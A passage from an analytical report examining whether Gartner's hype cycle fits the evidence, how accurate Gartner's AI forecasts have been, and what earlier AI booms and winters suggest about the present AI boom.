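Technologies that appeared only once could also lower the share that completes the cycle. If The Economist's figure of one-fifth covers only technologies that analysts tracked for several years, and a quarter of all entries appeared for only one year and never completed the cycle, the share for the whole list would be 15%. None of these corrections is likely to make the full cycle the usual outcome, because the share would have to rise from about 20% to more than 50%. But they could well change the odds of escaping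 the trough, where the estimate is only 10 percentage points below an even chance.

### Hype outside Gartner's charts

Researchers who measure hype themselves, instead of relying on analysts' placements, find peaks fairly often, but the peaks come in many shapes. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". According to Shi and Herniman, the study counted New York Times articles and found that coverage of gene therapy took 20 years to peak, then reached a second peak more than 20% higher than the first.

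Gartner's curve does not allow for that second peak, because its plateau is always lower than its peak. Press interest in gene therapy fell after the first peak, then rose to a new high. An analyst who applied the curve during the fall would have expected a trough and then a modest recovery, and would have been wrong about both the size and the timing of the recovery.

Shi and Herniman also discuss a study of Dutch alternative fuels by Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs, who collected several thousand public statements about the fuels' prospects between 2000 and 2008. Alkemade and Suurs found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels, and positive statements outnumbered negative ones. This is some of the better evidence for the first half of the curve, because they measured expectations instead of attention. But the record covers only eight years, so it provides little evidence on whether the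 fuels reached a plateau.

Shi and Herniman propose their own explanation for the curve's shape. They divide expectations into emotional ones, which spread and fade quickly, and logical ones, which form slowly because they depend on evidence. At first there is hardly any evidence, so emotional expectations dominate. As products appear and people learn what works, logical expectations replace them, and the total level of expectations falls before adoption begins.

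This theory fixes the problem with units, because both curves now measure people's expectations. The evidence for it is thin, though. It comes from interviews with experts about the history of impact investing (investing to solve social problems as well as to make money). The researchers classified the important events that the experts remembered from 2005 to 2018, and found that emotional appeals peaked around 2009 and then subsided, while logical ones rose steadily. Impact investing is a financial practice, not a technology, and the experts were recalling events up to 13 years old. Mullany argues that memory is what makes people believe in the hype cycle, so interviews about the past are a weak test of it.

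### A hype cycle in 100 days?

The study most directly relevant to AI is Truong (2025), *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*. Truong used software to score the tone of tweets about ChatGPT, Bing AI and Microsoft's Copilot from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Over the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release, the average score peaked at about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 roughly a month later, and settled at about 0.27 by the third month. Truong matched these movements to Gartner's peak, trough and plateau and concluded that generative AI follows the hype cycle.

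The match is weak. The fall of 0.13 is small on a scale from −1 to +1, and the recovery of 0.03 made up less than a quarter of it. The holidays may instead explain the peak. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so day 30 fell between Christmas and New Year, when social media posts tend to be more cheerful whatever the subject. Truong did not compare these tweets with tweets about other subjects, which could have shown whether the mood changed only for AI.

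The time scale is an even bigger problem. Truong found the whole cycle in just over three months, not the three to five years that Gartner considers common. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, within a week of the end of that period, so any plateau in the tweets was hardly a settled view of the technology. If the same curve appears in 100 days of tweets and in several decades of newspaper articles, it can't be used to predict when anything will happen.

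The tweet scores also measured sentiment, which is a poor guide to how many people use a technology. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, according to the bank UBS, while the average score was falling. A forecaster who took that fall as a sign of slowing adoption would have been badly wrong within weeks.

### The curve as a warning about psychology

The best case for the hype cycle is that people predictably overrate new technologies, even if what happens next is hard to predict. Linden and Fenn argued that most technologies follow the curve because people stay the same even as technologies change. They advised companies not to buy a technology just because it is fashionable, or dismiss one just because it has gone out of fashion. That advice is sound even if only a fifth of technologies, or none, complete the cycle.

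Early overconfidence about new technologies is plausible. Shi and Herniman draw on prospect theory, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky decisions. People tend to take more risks for a large but unlikely gain, as buyers of lottery tickets do, and become more cautious when a gain is nearly certain. A new technology at first offers a large but unlikely gain, so people are receptive to optimistic claims about it. Once it works well enough for customers to have something to lose, they look more closely at its faults.

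A hype peak doesn't require anyone to be irrational, however. Hashemi and colleagues built a mathematical model in which it comes entirely from delay. The public's enthusiasm depends on how many pieces of encouraging information are in a shared pool. The rules are simple, and the numbers here are invented:

1. Ten new pieces of information enter the pool each week, all of them encouraging.
2. Experts can review 50 pieces a week, and they always take the ones that have waited longest.
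3. If a piece has waited less than four weeks, the expert still finds it encouraging and returns it to the pool. If it has waited longer, its flaws have come to light and the expert throws it away.

For the first 24 weeks the experts discard nothing, and the pool grows by ten pieces a week. In week 20 it holds 200, which takes the experts four weeks to get through. Every piece that joins from then on will have waited too long by the time an expert reaches it, but the experts don't discover this until week 24, when the pool holds 240. They then discard 50 pieces a week while only ten arrive, so the pool shrinks by 40 a week, to 40 pieces in week 29. Enthusiasm therefore builds for 24 weeks and collapses in five, even though new information arrives at a constant rate.

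The model shows how a collapse could happen, but not how often it does. Hashemi and colleagues assume that every piece of information starts out encouraging and that doubts never turn back into enthusiasm, so disillusionment is built in. Their model also leaves out how the technology matures. Under its rules, the pool in the example would refill and collapse every 25 weeks without ever reaching a plateau, which is closer to Linden and Fenn's "phoenix" technologies than to the standard curve.

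They also studied how soon an observer could tell that the collapse had begun. Detecting it sooner meant accepting more false alarms. Real forecasters face the same trade-off with less information, because they don't know the rules.

Mullany's explanation for the model's popularity is also psychological. People think of technologies they use today, remember that the early claims about them were exaggerated, and conclude that exaggeration followed by success is normal. They forget the overhyped technologies that disappeared and the ones that succeeded without much hype. Mullany compares this pattern to the "hero's journey", the plot in which a hero suffers a defeat before winning. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* makes the same criticism of academic theories of innovation, in which a young technology struggles against an established system until it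 wins the market.

Hype can also affect what happens to a technology. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde studied the excitement about hydrogen and fuel cells. They argue that hype can push companies to stop waiting for each other and start investing, and that in this case it set off a real race to innovate as well as a race to make bigger promises. Disappointment followed. A forecaster who discounts the boldest claims about a new technology should therefore also allow for the money and people those claims attract, which can make the technology better than it would otherwise have been.

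## How accurate have Gartner's forecasts about AI been?

Gartner's record on AI is mixed, and most of its time estimates haven't come due yet. Of the four in the table below that have, three were roughly right, all for software, and the one for autonomous vehicles was wrong by at least four years. Gartner also dropped generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) from its best-known chart a few months before ChatGPT came out.

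### What Gartner's estimates mean

Gartner publishes several hype cycles a year that cover AI. The best-known one covers emerging technologies. Analysts choose its 30 or so "must-know" entries from the more than 2,000 technologies they profile (Gartner, 2025). Others cover AI as a whole, generative AI and, in 2026, AI agents.

Gartner has lowered the share of the target audience that must adopt a technology for it to reach the plateau, from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2023 (Jaffri, 2023, *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2023*). This makes the same time estimate easier to meet. In July 2023, Gartner estimated that generative AI would reach the plateau in two to five years, in effect forecasting that about a fifth of the target audience would be using it by some date between 2025 and 2028.

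### Scoring the time estimates

The estimates below come from the emerging-technologies charts for 2015, 2017 and 2025 and the AI charts for 2023 and 2024. Adding each estimate to the year of its chart gives the date it falls due.

| Technology | Chart | Phase | Years to plateau | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 2015 | Past the peak | 2–5 | 2017–20 | Probably right |
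| Autonomous vehicles | 2015 | Peak | 5–10 | 2020–25 | Wrong |
| Deep learning | 2017 | Peak | 2–5 | 2019–22 | Probably right |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2017 | Past the peak | More than 10 | After 2027 | Open |
| AGI | 2017 | Trigger | More than 10 | After 2027 | Open |
| Computer vision | 2023 | Slope | Under 2 | By 2025 | Right |
| Generative AI | 2023 | Peak | 2–5 | 2025–28 | Met on adoption, open on returns |
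| Foundation models | 2023 | Peak | 5–10 | 2028–33 | Open |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2024 | Slope | 5–10 | 2029–34 | Open |
| AI agents | 2025 | Near the peak | 2–5 | 2027–30 | Open |
| AGI | 2025 | Trigger | More than 10 | After 2035 | Open |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human intelligence in all areas. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

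The three successes are less impressive than they look. The best evidence for machine learning is a Gartner survey from early 2019, which found that 37% of organisations had put AI to use in some form. That is above either threshold, but the figure covers more than machine learning. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was behind most face recognition, speech recognition and machine translation by 2022. But Gartner moved it from the AI chart to a chart for data science in 2023, so there is no final placement to check. Computer vision entered the plateau in 2024, as forecast. However, the 2023 report already put its adoption at 20% to 50% of the target audience, so by Gartner's threshold it had reached the plateau before Gartner made the forecast.

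Gartner's 2015 estimate for autonomous vehicles was too early. Its *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) placed them on the slope of enlightenment, five to ten years from the plateau. They would therefore reach the plateau in 2029 at the earliest, four years after the last date the 2015 estimate allowed. By 2017 Gartner had already changed its estimate to more than ten years, which looks much better today.

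According to the 2024 report, unexpectedly high development costs and developers' liability for accidents held the cars back. Carmakers postponed some automated motorway features because real roads were too varied. Cruise, a robotaxi company, laid off nearly a quarter of its staff after an accident in 2023. In 2003, Linden and Fenn had already listed the need for new infrastructure and regulatory approval as signs that a technology would mature slowly, so Gartner's analysts had reasons to be more cautious in 2015.

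Four results are too few to establish an accuracy rate. These four probably make Gartner look more accurate than it was, because they are technologies that people still talk about, while many others appeared on a chart once and vanished.

Some estimates also stay the same from year to year, which moves the forecast date a year later each time. In 2023, Gartner put edge AI, which runs models on phones and other devices instead of in data centres, less than two years from the plateau, as it was entering the trough. A year later it was still around the trough, and the estimate was still less than two years. Other estimates change sharply, such as the one for foundation models, which went from five to ten years in 2023 to two to five in 2024. That moved the expected plateau from 2028–33 to 2026–29.

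### Generative AI before and after ChatGPT

Gartner included generative AI on its emerging-technologies chart in 2020, and apparently in 2021, but dropped it in 2022, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025). Gartner published the 2022 chart in August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Generative AI returned on the 2023 chart, at the peak, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Re-Debuts Atop Gartner’s 2023 Hype Cycle* (2023).

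Gartner's 2022 emerging-technologies chart did list foundation models, and its separate AI chart for that year placed them near the peak. Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner’s AI hype*, a software company's review of the AI charts, identifies them as the entry that defined 2022. A careful reader could therefore have found the right technology under another name. But its position would not have prepared that reader for ChatGPT's estimated 100 million users by January 2023, because a hype cycle does not show how large a technology will become.

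In 2025 Gartner dropped generative AI from the emerging-technologies chart again, this time presumably because it was no longer emerging.

On the Gartner charts that continued to include it, generative AI moved along the curve much as the model predicts. Gartner (2024) placed it past the peak, and by 2025 it was sliding into the trough, according to the Financial Times' *Generative AI’s rapid journey through the ‘hype cycle’*. This is weaker evidence for the curve than it seems, because the analysts who drew the curve also decided when generative AI had entered the trough, and their definition of the trough changed. In the 2023 and 2024 reports, a technology in the trough "rapidly becomes unfashionable" and media interest wanes. In Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), its AI chart for Chinese-speaking clients, the trough is where early adopters report performance problems and low returns.

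Generative AI fits the newer definition far better. It is hard to argue that it had become unfashionable in 2025, when Gartner also put AI agents at the peak, since most of these agents run on the same large language models. If we treat the two as one technology, its hype moved to a new product that year rather than falling into a trough.

### Half the market, but no plateau

None of the 30 technologies on Gartner's 2026 chart for generative AI had reached the plateau, according to Hwang, a Digital Today reporter summarizing an article in The Register. Gartner placed generative AI applications such as coding assistants on the slope, although more than half of their target market had already adopted them. Gartner's threshold for the plateau is about 20% adoption, so by that measure alone these applications should already have reached it.

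Both can be true because adoption is only part of Gartner's definition. The benefits also have to be "demonstrated and accepted", and the tools have to be stable, in their second or third generation. A company can count as an adopter when one team uses a coding assistant, whether or not the company as a whole benefits. In a Gartner survey, only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

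But this explanation makes the 2023 estimate harder to score. In an interview for MarTech's *What does the future hold for genAI?*, Jaffri said the estimate was about when organisations of all sizes would really be using generative AI, mostly as features in software they bought. Jaffri added that the productivity gains would take longer to understand. By that standard the forecast has come true, well before its 2028 deadline. If the plateau also requires proven returns, the outcome is still undecided. That may change before long, because Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), published in July, forecasts that generative AI applications and virtual assistants will reach the plateau "soon".

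Gartner's placements also depend on how broadly its analysts define a technology. In January 2026 Lovelock expected AI as a whole to spend the year in the trough, while some of the most widely used AI products were climbing the slope. People can therefore cite Gartner for the same year to argue either that AI is recovering or that it is stuck.

### Forecasts with percentages

Gartner also makes predictions that have a number and a deadline, and two of those about generative AI have come due or nearly so.

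In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept, a small trial of whether an idea works. The forecast was probably right, as S&P Global, a financial data company, reported in 2025 that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before they reached production.

Gartner's forecast that at least 30% of generative AI projects would be abandoned after proof of concept was not very demanding. In a Gartner survey published in 2022, before the generative AI boom, only 54% of AI projects made it from pilot to production. Pilots and proofs of concept aren't quite the same thing, but someone who assumed that generative AI projects would fail as often as earlier AI projects would have expected about 46% to fail, which is above Gartner's minimum. The words "at least" also made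 the forecast easier to meet, because any result from 30% to 100% would have counted as correct.

Gartner's other forecast was bolder. In October 2023, Gartner (2023) predicted that more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models or deployed applications built on them by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2023. Whether this came true depends on which organisations count as enterprises. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found that 71% of organisations in its survey were regularly using generative AI by July 2024, so more than 80% of companies like those had probably tried it by 2026. Suer and Lett's *Generative and Agentic AI in 2026*, a report from the consultancy Dresner Advisory, put overall adoption of any kind of AI below 50%. Official statistics, which include many small firms, give even lower figures.

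The forecast was therefore probably right for large companies and wrong for businesses in general. But Gartner was right to expect very fast growth, and it did so while generative AI was at the peak of its own hype cycle. Its analysts evidently didn't expect the coming trough to stop companies from adopting the technology, so people who took "trough" to mean "slow adoption" were inferring something Gartner hadn't claimed.

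Other predictions can't be scored. In the same announcement, Gartner said that organisations that put AI transparency, trust and security into practice would see a 50% improvement in "adoption, business goals and user acceptance" by 2026, but it didn't say how to measure any of the three.

### AI agents

Gartner's 2024 emerging-technologies chart had no entry for AI agents, but it listed "autonomous agents" and "multiagent systems". Gartner also made autonomous AI one of that year's four themes, so its analysts had seen the trend coming. In 2025, AI agents replaced both entries and sat just short of the peak. A month earlier, Gartner (2025) had placed them at the peak on its AI chart. A researcher who tracked only the names on the emerging-technologies chart would wrongly conclude that AI agents had appeared suddenly and autonomous agents had vanished. In Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle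 for Agentic AI Reveals*, agentic AI is still at the peak.

In June 2025, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk controls. The forecast has about 13 months left to run. If about 46% of AI projects never reached production before agents existed, a 40% cancellation rate would be normal and wouldn't show that agents had done worse than other AI.

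The result will also depend on which projects people count. Suppose companies had 100 agent projects in June 2025 and start another 300 by the end of 2027. They cancel 50 of the original projects and 70 of the newer ones. The forecast would then be right for the original projects, with 50% cancelled, but wrong for all 400, with only 30% cancelled. Gartner would need to specify which group it means before the deadline.

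Gartner's survey figure for AI agents may be out of date. Its 2026 survey of chief information officers and other technology executives found that 17% of organisations had deployed agents. Gartner usually collects the answers in the middle of the year before the one in the survey's name, so the 17% probably describes 2025. More than 60% of the organisations expected to deploy agents within two years, the fastest planned adoption of any emerging technology in the survey. That can happen despite the cancellations, because a company that cancels two agent projects and keeps one has still deployed agents.

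### Artificial general intelligence

In 2017, Gartner estimated that AGI was more than ten years away, and it gave the same estimate in 2023, 2024 and 2025. According to BigDATAwire, AGI moved backwards on Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2025.

Gartner's estimate that AGI is "more than ten years" away has no upper limit, so it covers 2036 as well as 2100. Nobody can show that it is wrong until AGI arrives, and Gartner renews it every year. The earliest date consistent with the estimate moved from 2027 in the 2017 chart to 2035 in the 2025 chart. The estimate could still be right, but it gives forecasters only a lower limit that moves later each year, and no probabilities.

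Jaffri told MarTech that Gartner was partly hedging. Gartner can mark technologies that it expects to become obsolete before they reach the plateau, and Jaffri acknowledged an argument that AGI will never happen. Gartner instead chose "more than ten years" because people define AGI in so many different ways and because its analysts thought AGI needed many more breakthroughs. Those are reasonable grounds for uncertainty, but they would justify a wide range of dates at least as well as a late one.

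Gartner's "years to mainstream adoption" also run until about a fifth of the target audience is using a technology, which can be long after someone first builds it. Most people want an AGI forecast to predict when AGI will first be built. If a company built AGI in 2031 and it took five years to reach a fifth of its market, Gartner's 2025 estimate would be correct, but anyone who had relied on it to plan for AGI being built after 2035 would have been at least four years late.

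### Returns and capability

Most of Gartner's placements reflect how companies feel about what they are getting from a technology. Jaffri said that an organisation could avoid the trough if it chose its uses carefully, measured success and was realistic about what the models could do. The trough therefore depends partly on how well a company manages its expectations. In 2024 Gartner's analysts wrote that generative AI had, in most cases, not yet delivered the business value that companies expected, which could have been true whether the models were improving quickly or not at all.

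AI models were still improving when Gartner moved generative AI into the trough in 2025, so it would have been wrong to take the move as a sign that their capabilities were levelling off. According to BigDATAwire, reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, released that January, let organisations automate more complex tasks than earlier chatbots could handle.

Rapid improvement can even help push a technology backwards on the curve. In 2024 Gartner moved cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, back from their 2023 position. So many services based on generative AI had come onto the market that customers were having trouble with capacity, reliability, unpredictable costs and frequent model updates, which suppliers mostly make to improve the models.

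## What do AI's earlier booms and winters say about the present boom?

People who expect the present AI boom to end badly often cite earlier slumps, which show that funding can dry up when researchers promise too much. But there have been only two, historians dispute the first, and neither helps much in predicting when this boom might end. Since 2018 several writers have announced that AI was reaching its limits, and so far they have been wrong about its capabilities every time.

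An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the two main ones to 1974–80 and 1987–93.

### The disputed winter of the 1970s

AI's first boom began in the 1950s with very large promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to do every job in an organisation.

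Machine translation lost its funding first. The American government had paid researchers for about a decade to translate Russian documents automatically, and in November 1966 the ALPAC committee reported on the results. It calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, because people took twice as long to read the machine's version. It also found no shortage of translators. Hutchins (1996) agrees in *ALPAC* that the translations were poor, but thinks the committee was unfair to compare general-purpose systems with a 1954 demonstration built for a few selected sentences.

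American government funding for machine translation largely stopped for about twenty years. The committee put past spending at $20 million, but Hutchins estimates $12–13 million, because the committee's total included computer equipment and its own costs. Funding ended less suddenly than people remember. Georgetown University's project, which the committee criticised, had received no money since 1963, while the University of Texas continued its work until 1975.

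Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who did not work on AI, to survey the field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he divided it into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He saw respectable progress in the first two, though less than people had hoped, and little reason to fund the bridge. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex, until the government's £350 million Alvey programme revived it in 1983.

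*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered his supposedly independent report. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writing that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

In the United States most of the money came from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In 1969 Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use, and after Lighthill's report DARPA moved money out of robotics. It also ended a speech-recognition programme worth $3 million a year, amid a dispute over whether the best system had met its targets. But according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's funding of the three leading universities did not "diminish much".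 DARPA mainly demanded more reports and practical results.

Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. The main American association for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Joining an association costs little, so the growth is better evidence of interest than of funding, but it is still hard to reconcile with a collapse of the whole field.

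### The collapse of the late 1980s

The second boom was about expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) said that two expert systems that helped configure its computers saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan's plans for advanced computers frightened other governments into spending, and in 1983 DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to Strategic Computing, a programme whose goals included a self-driving army vehicle.

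In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, described a worst case for the next five years, which he called unlikely, in which DARPA's Strategic Computing program collapsed, the start-ups failed, and researchers renamed their projects to keep their funding. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) reports that most of it happened. DARPA dropped the program's autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987.

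Companies such as Symbolics, one of the firms Phillips (1999) studied in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, sold expensive computers designed to run the AI language Lisp. They lost their market when ordinary workstations became good enough. Expert systems failed more slowly. Companies had bought them to replace scarce experts, then found they had to hire other experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

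Federal spending on AI research was still rising when the AI companies declined. It rose every year from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, a year into the supposed winter. Figures for its later fall are incomplete. DARPA's annual information sciences budget, which paid for some basic AI research, fell 37% between 1991 and 1996, from $35 million to $22 million, but DARPA was also spending about $60 million on an applied programme that included AI.

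Measured by conference attendance, the slump lasted much longer than the six years usually given. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2024) reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, hit its low around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. In South Korea, however, publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Research continued, often under other names. IBM had been training speech recognisers on large amounts of text since the 1970s without calling the work AI, and by the late 1990s people could dictate to a home computer. Neural networks, which AI textbooks of the 1980s ignored, were reading cheques for banks by 1996. Today's AI descends mainly from this work, not from expert systems. A forecaster in 1990 who expected AI companies to struggle would have been right, but would have learned little about capability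 by watching only what people called AI.

### The boom that histories leave out

Lists of AI booms also have gaps. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and his colleagues proposed a "Semantic Web", in which web pages would carry data that software could interpret. Programs called agents would book appointments or find information for their users. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes a research boom that lasted from about 2000 to 2010 and then faded.

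A paper co-written by Hyvönen placed 16 illustrated histories of AI on a common scale from −10 (winter) to +10 (summer). The histories showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentioned the Semantic Web or software agents as a boom. Hyvönen has a stake in the Semantic Web's reputation, having worked on it for many years, but the omission is easy to check. Forecasters who count past booms from these histories will miss one that achieved much less than its supporters had hoped.

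### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson, an economist who moved to Silicon Valley in 1984 to join the expert-systems boom, forecast the end of the next one in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* (2016). The post says almost nothing about history. Its argument is economic:

1. Most of the value of predicting things from data comes from many small, simple uses, just as most of the value of pipes might come from small pipes.
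2. Deep learning needs a lot of data and skilled staff, so it suits only a few very large problems. It is like an invention that improves only the biggest pipes.
3. Most firms would gain more from cleaning up their data and using simple statistics.
4. If the technology were about to transform the economy, it would already be bringing in huge new revenue in many different areas, and it wasn't.
5. The boom rested on hopes of such a transformation, so it "must soon bust".

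This was a good argument about the technology of 2016. In the LessWrong discussion of *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, one commenter asked whether the boom would bust, or whether more general systems that needed less data would replace those of the time. The second possibility came true. A developer now trains one large language model at great expense, and millions of people use it for small jobs without collecting any data of their own. A few companies bear the cost that made deep learning unsuitable for small uses, and they spread it over all their customers.

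Hanson's fourth step gave readers a way to check the forecast, and the revenue has since arrived, at least for suppliers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua. That money is a cost to the companies buying the chips, so it doesn't show that their customers are getting value. Hanson also wrote that deep learning could not remake the world economy in two decades, a claim that can't be settled until 2036.

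Robin Hanson has said that waves of excitement about AI come roughly every 30 years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the current boom looked no different from earlier ones from the outside, that innovation mostly comes in many small steps, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. If progress is gradual, there should be plenty of warning before anything dramatic happens.

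People who took the forecast seriously disagreed about what would confirm it. In *Another AI winter*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that a company cutting 20% of its staff to concentrate on research would prove little. Another replied that a retreat from applications to research is exactly what happens in a winter.

### Claims that AI had peaked

Hanson was early, and other sceptics followed. In May 2018 the machine-learning researcher Filip Piekniewski argued in a blog post, *AI winter is well on its way*, that results were improving far more slowly than the computing power used to produce them was growing. In June 2020 Cross wrote in The Economist, in *An understanding of AI’s limitations is starting to sink in*, that enthusiasm was stalling and that the technology faced fundamental limits without another breakthrough, but thought a full winter unlikely. In March 2022 the cognitive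 scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that making models larger would not make them reliable.

Later claims were more about money. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, called AI a bubble and asked what would be left when it burst. In August 2024 The Economist reported that the shares of Western AI companies had fallen 10% from their peak, and that the proportion of American firms using AI had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%. In August 2025 Michael Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, wrote that the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 had ended the belief that AI was advancing towards superhuman intelligence, and told readers to prepare for a crash.

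| Date | Who | What was ending | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Piekniewski | Capability gains, enthusiasm | Wrong on both |
| June 2020 | Cross | Enthusiasm; capability gains, without a breakthrough | Wrong on both |
| March 2022 | Marcus | Capability gains from larger models | Wrong on capability, partly right on reliability |
| December 2023 | Doctorow | Investment | No crash yet, and no deadline |
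| August 2024 | The Economist | Investor enthusiasm, adoption | Wrong on both |
| August 2025 | Hiltzik | Belief in rapid capability gains, investment | Wrong on capability, no crash yet |

Cross's claims about AI's capabilities soon proved wrong. OpenAI had described GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, only weeks before the article. Cross also wrote that driverless cars might never arrive, but four months later Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona.

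By late 2026 there was a very wide gap between these claims and what the technology could do. In October OpenAI published manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch, and its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. That is a much bigger jump than one would expect from Hanson's view of innovation.

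Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are less dependable on open-ended work. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. Marcus's complaint about reliability is therefore still partly right. Marcus also recommended combining neural networks with programs that follow explicit logical rules, and mathematicians now check many AI proofs with Lean, a program of this kind.

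The Economist's adoption figure reversed within months, and the share of American firms using AI had passed 9% by mid-2025. Only the investment claims could still come true, and most have no deadline. These six claims aren't a random sample, since people remember bold predictions that failed. Still, as with railways and the internet, bad news for investors did not reliably predict that the technology would stop improving.

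### Promises that came too early

Optimists have also forecast badly, mostly by getting the timing wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Several car and technology companies set deadlines for driverless cars. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

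| Date | Who | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Simon | Machines able to do every job in organisations | Before 1985 | Wrong, and still not true in 2026 |
| 2016 | Hinton | AI better than radiologists | 2021–26 | Wrong as a forecast about the whole job |
| 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service | 2021 | Wrong |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars | 2021 | Wrong |
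| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Wrong |
| 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Too early |

Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022. But Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025, so the technology arrived several years late and on a much smaller scale than promised. Gartner made a similar mistake in 2015, when it expected widespread adoption by 2025. Amodei's forecast was off by less. AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories by late 2026, though other companies were further behind.

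A forecast can be right that AI will do a task well but wrong that it will replace the people whose job includes that task. In radiology, for example, AI has become valuable without replacing radiologists. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that, in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it.

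Adding a few years to every forecast would be the wrong way to correct for all this. Cross noted that an AI system beat a top player at Go, an ancient board game, years or even decades before experts expected. Promises have been least reliable where deployment was the hard part. The car companies set deadlines for products that had to work safely on real roads, whereas a Go program or a mathematical proof doesn't need a regulator's approval and does little damage when it fails.

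### What two winters can support

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises*, counts the present boom as AI's third and observes that busts have always followed the earlier ones. A standard way to turn so few cases into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession:

probability = (times it happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

Two busts after two booms give 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. If Haigh is right that the first winter didn't happen, the estimate falls to 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, which is also what the rule gives with no cases. Counting the Semantic Web as a third bust raises the original 75% to 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. So how one episode is classified changes the estimate more than any evidence about the present boom could.

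The dates of the earlier booms are even less informative. By the usual chronology, the first lasted 18 years, from 1956 to 1974, and the second seven, from 1980 to 1987. If the present boom began with the 2012 advances in image recognition, a length between those two would mean it ends between 2019 and 2030, and much of that period has already passed.

The present boom also differs from the earlier ones in ways that bear on why those ended. AI researchers in the 1960s had almost nothing to sell, so they depended on a few government officials for funding, and a single critical report could seriously harm them. In the 1980s there were AI products, but the market was tiny. Even in the late 1990s, the National Research Council's figures imply that commercial AI in North America was worth only about $360 million. More than a billion people now use AI, and they can try it without hiring a specialist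 to maintain a set of rules.

The present boom also involves far more money. Allowing for inflation, the American government's AI research budget for 1988 would cover about eight hours of the capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, though not all of that spending was for AI. Paying customers make interest in AI much less likely to vanish as it did around 1990, but they don't rule out a crash. Funding is still concentrated. A research council or a defence agency could once start a winter by withdrawing its support, and today a handful of company boards and their lenders could cut most of the money for new computing power.

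## Do past adoption lags predict how fast AI will spread?

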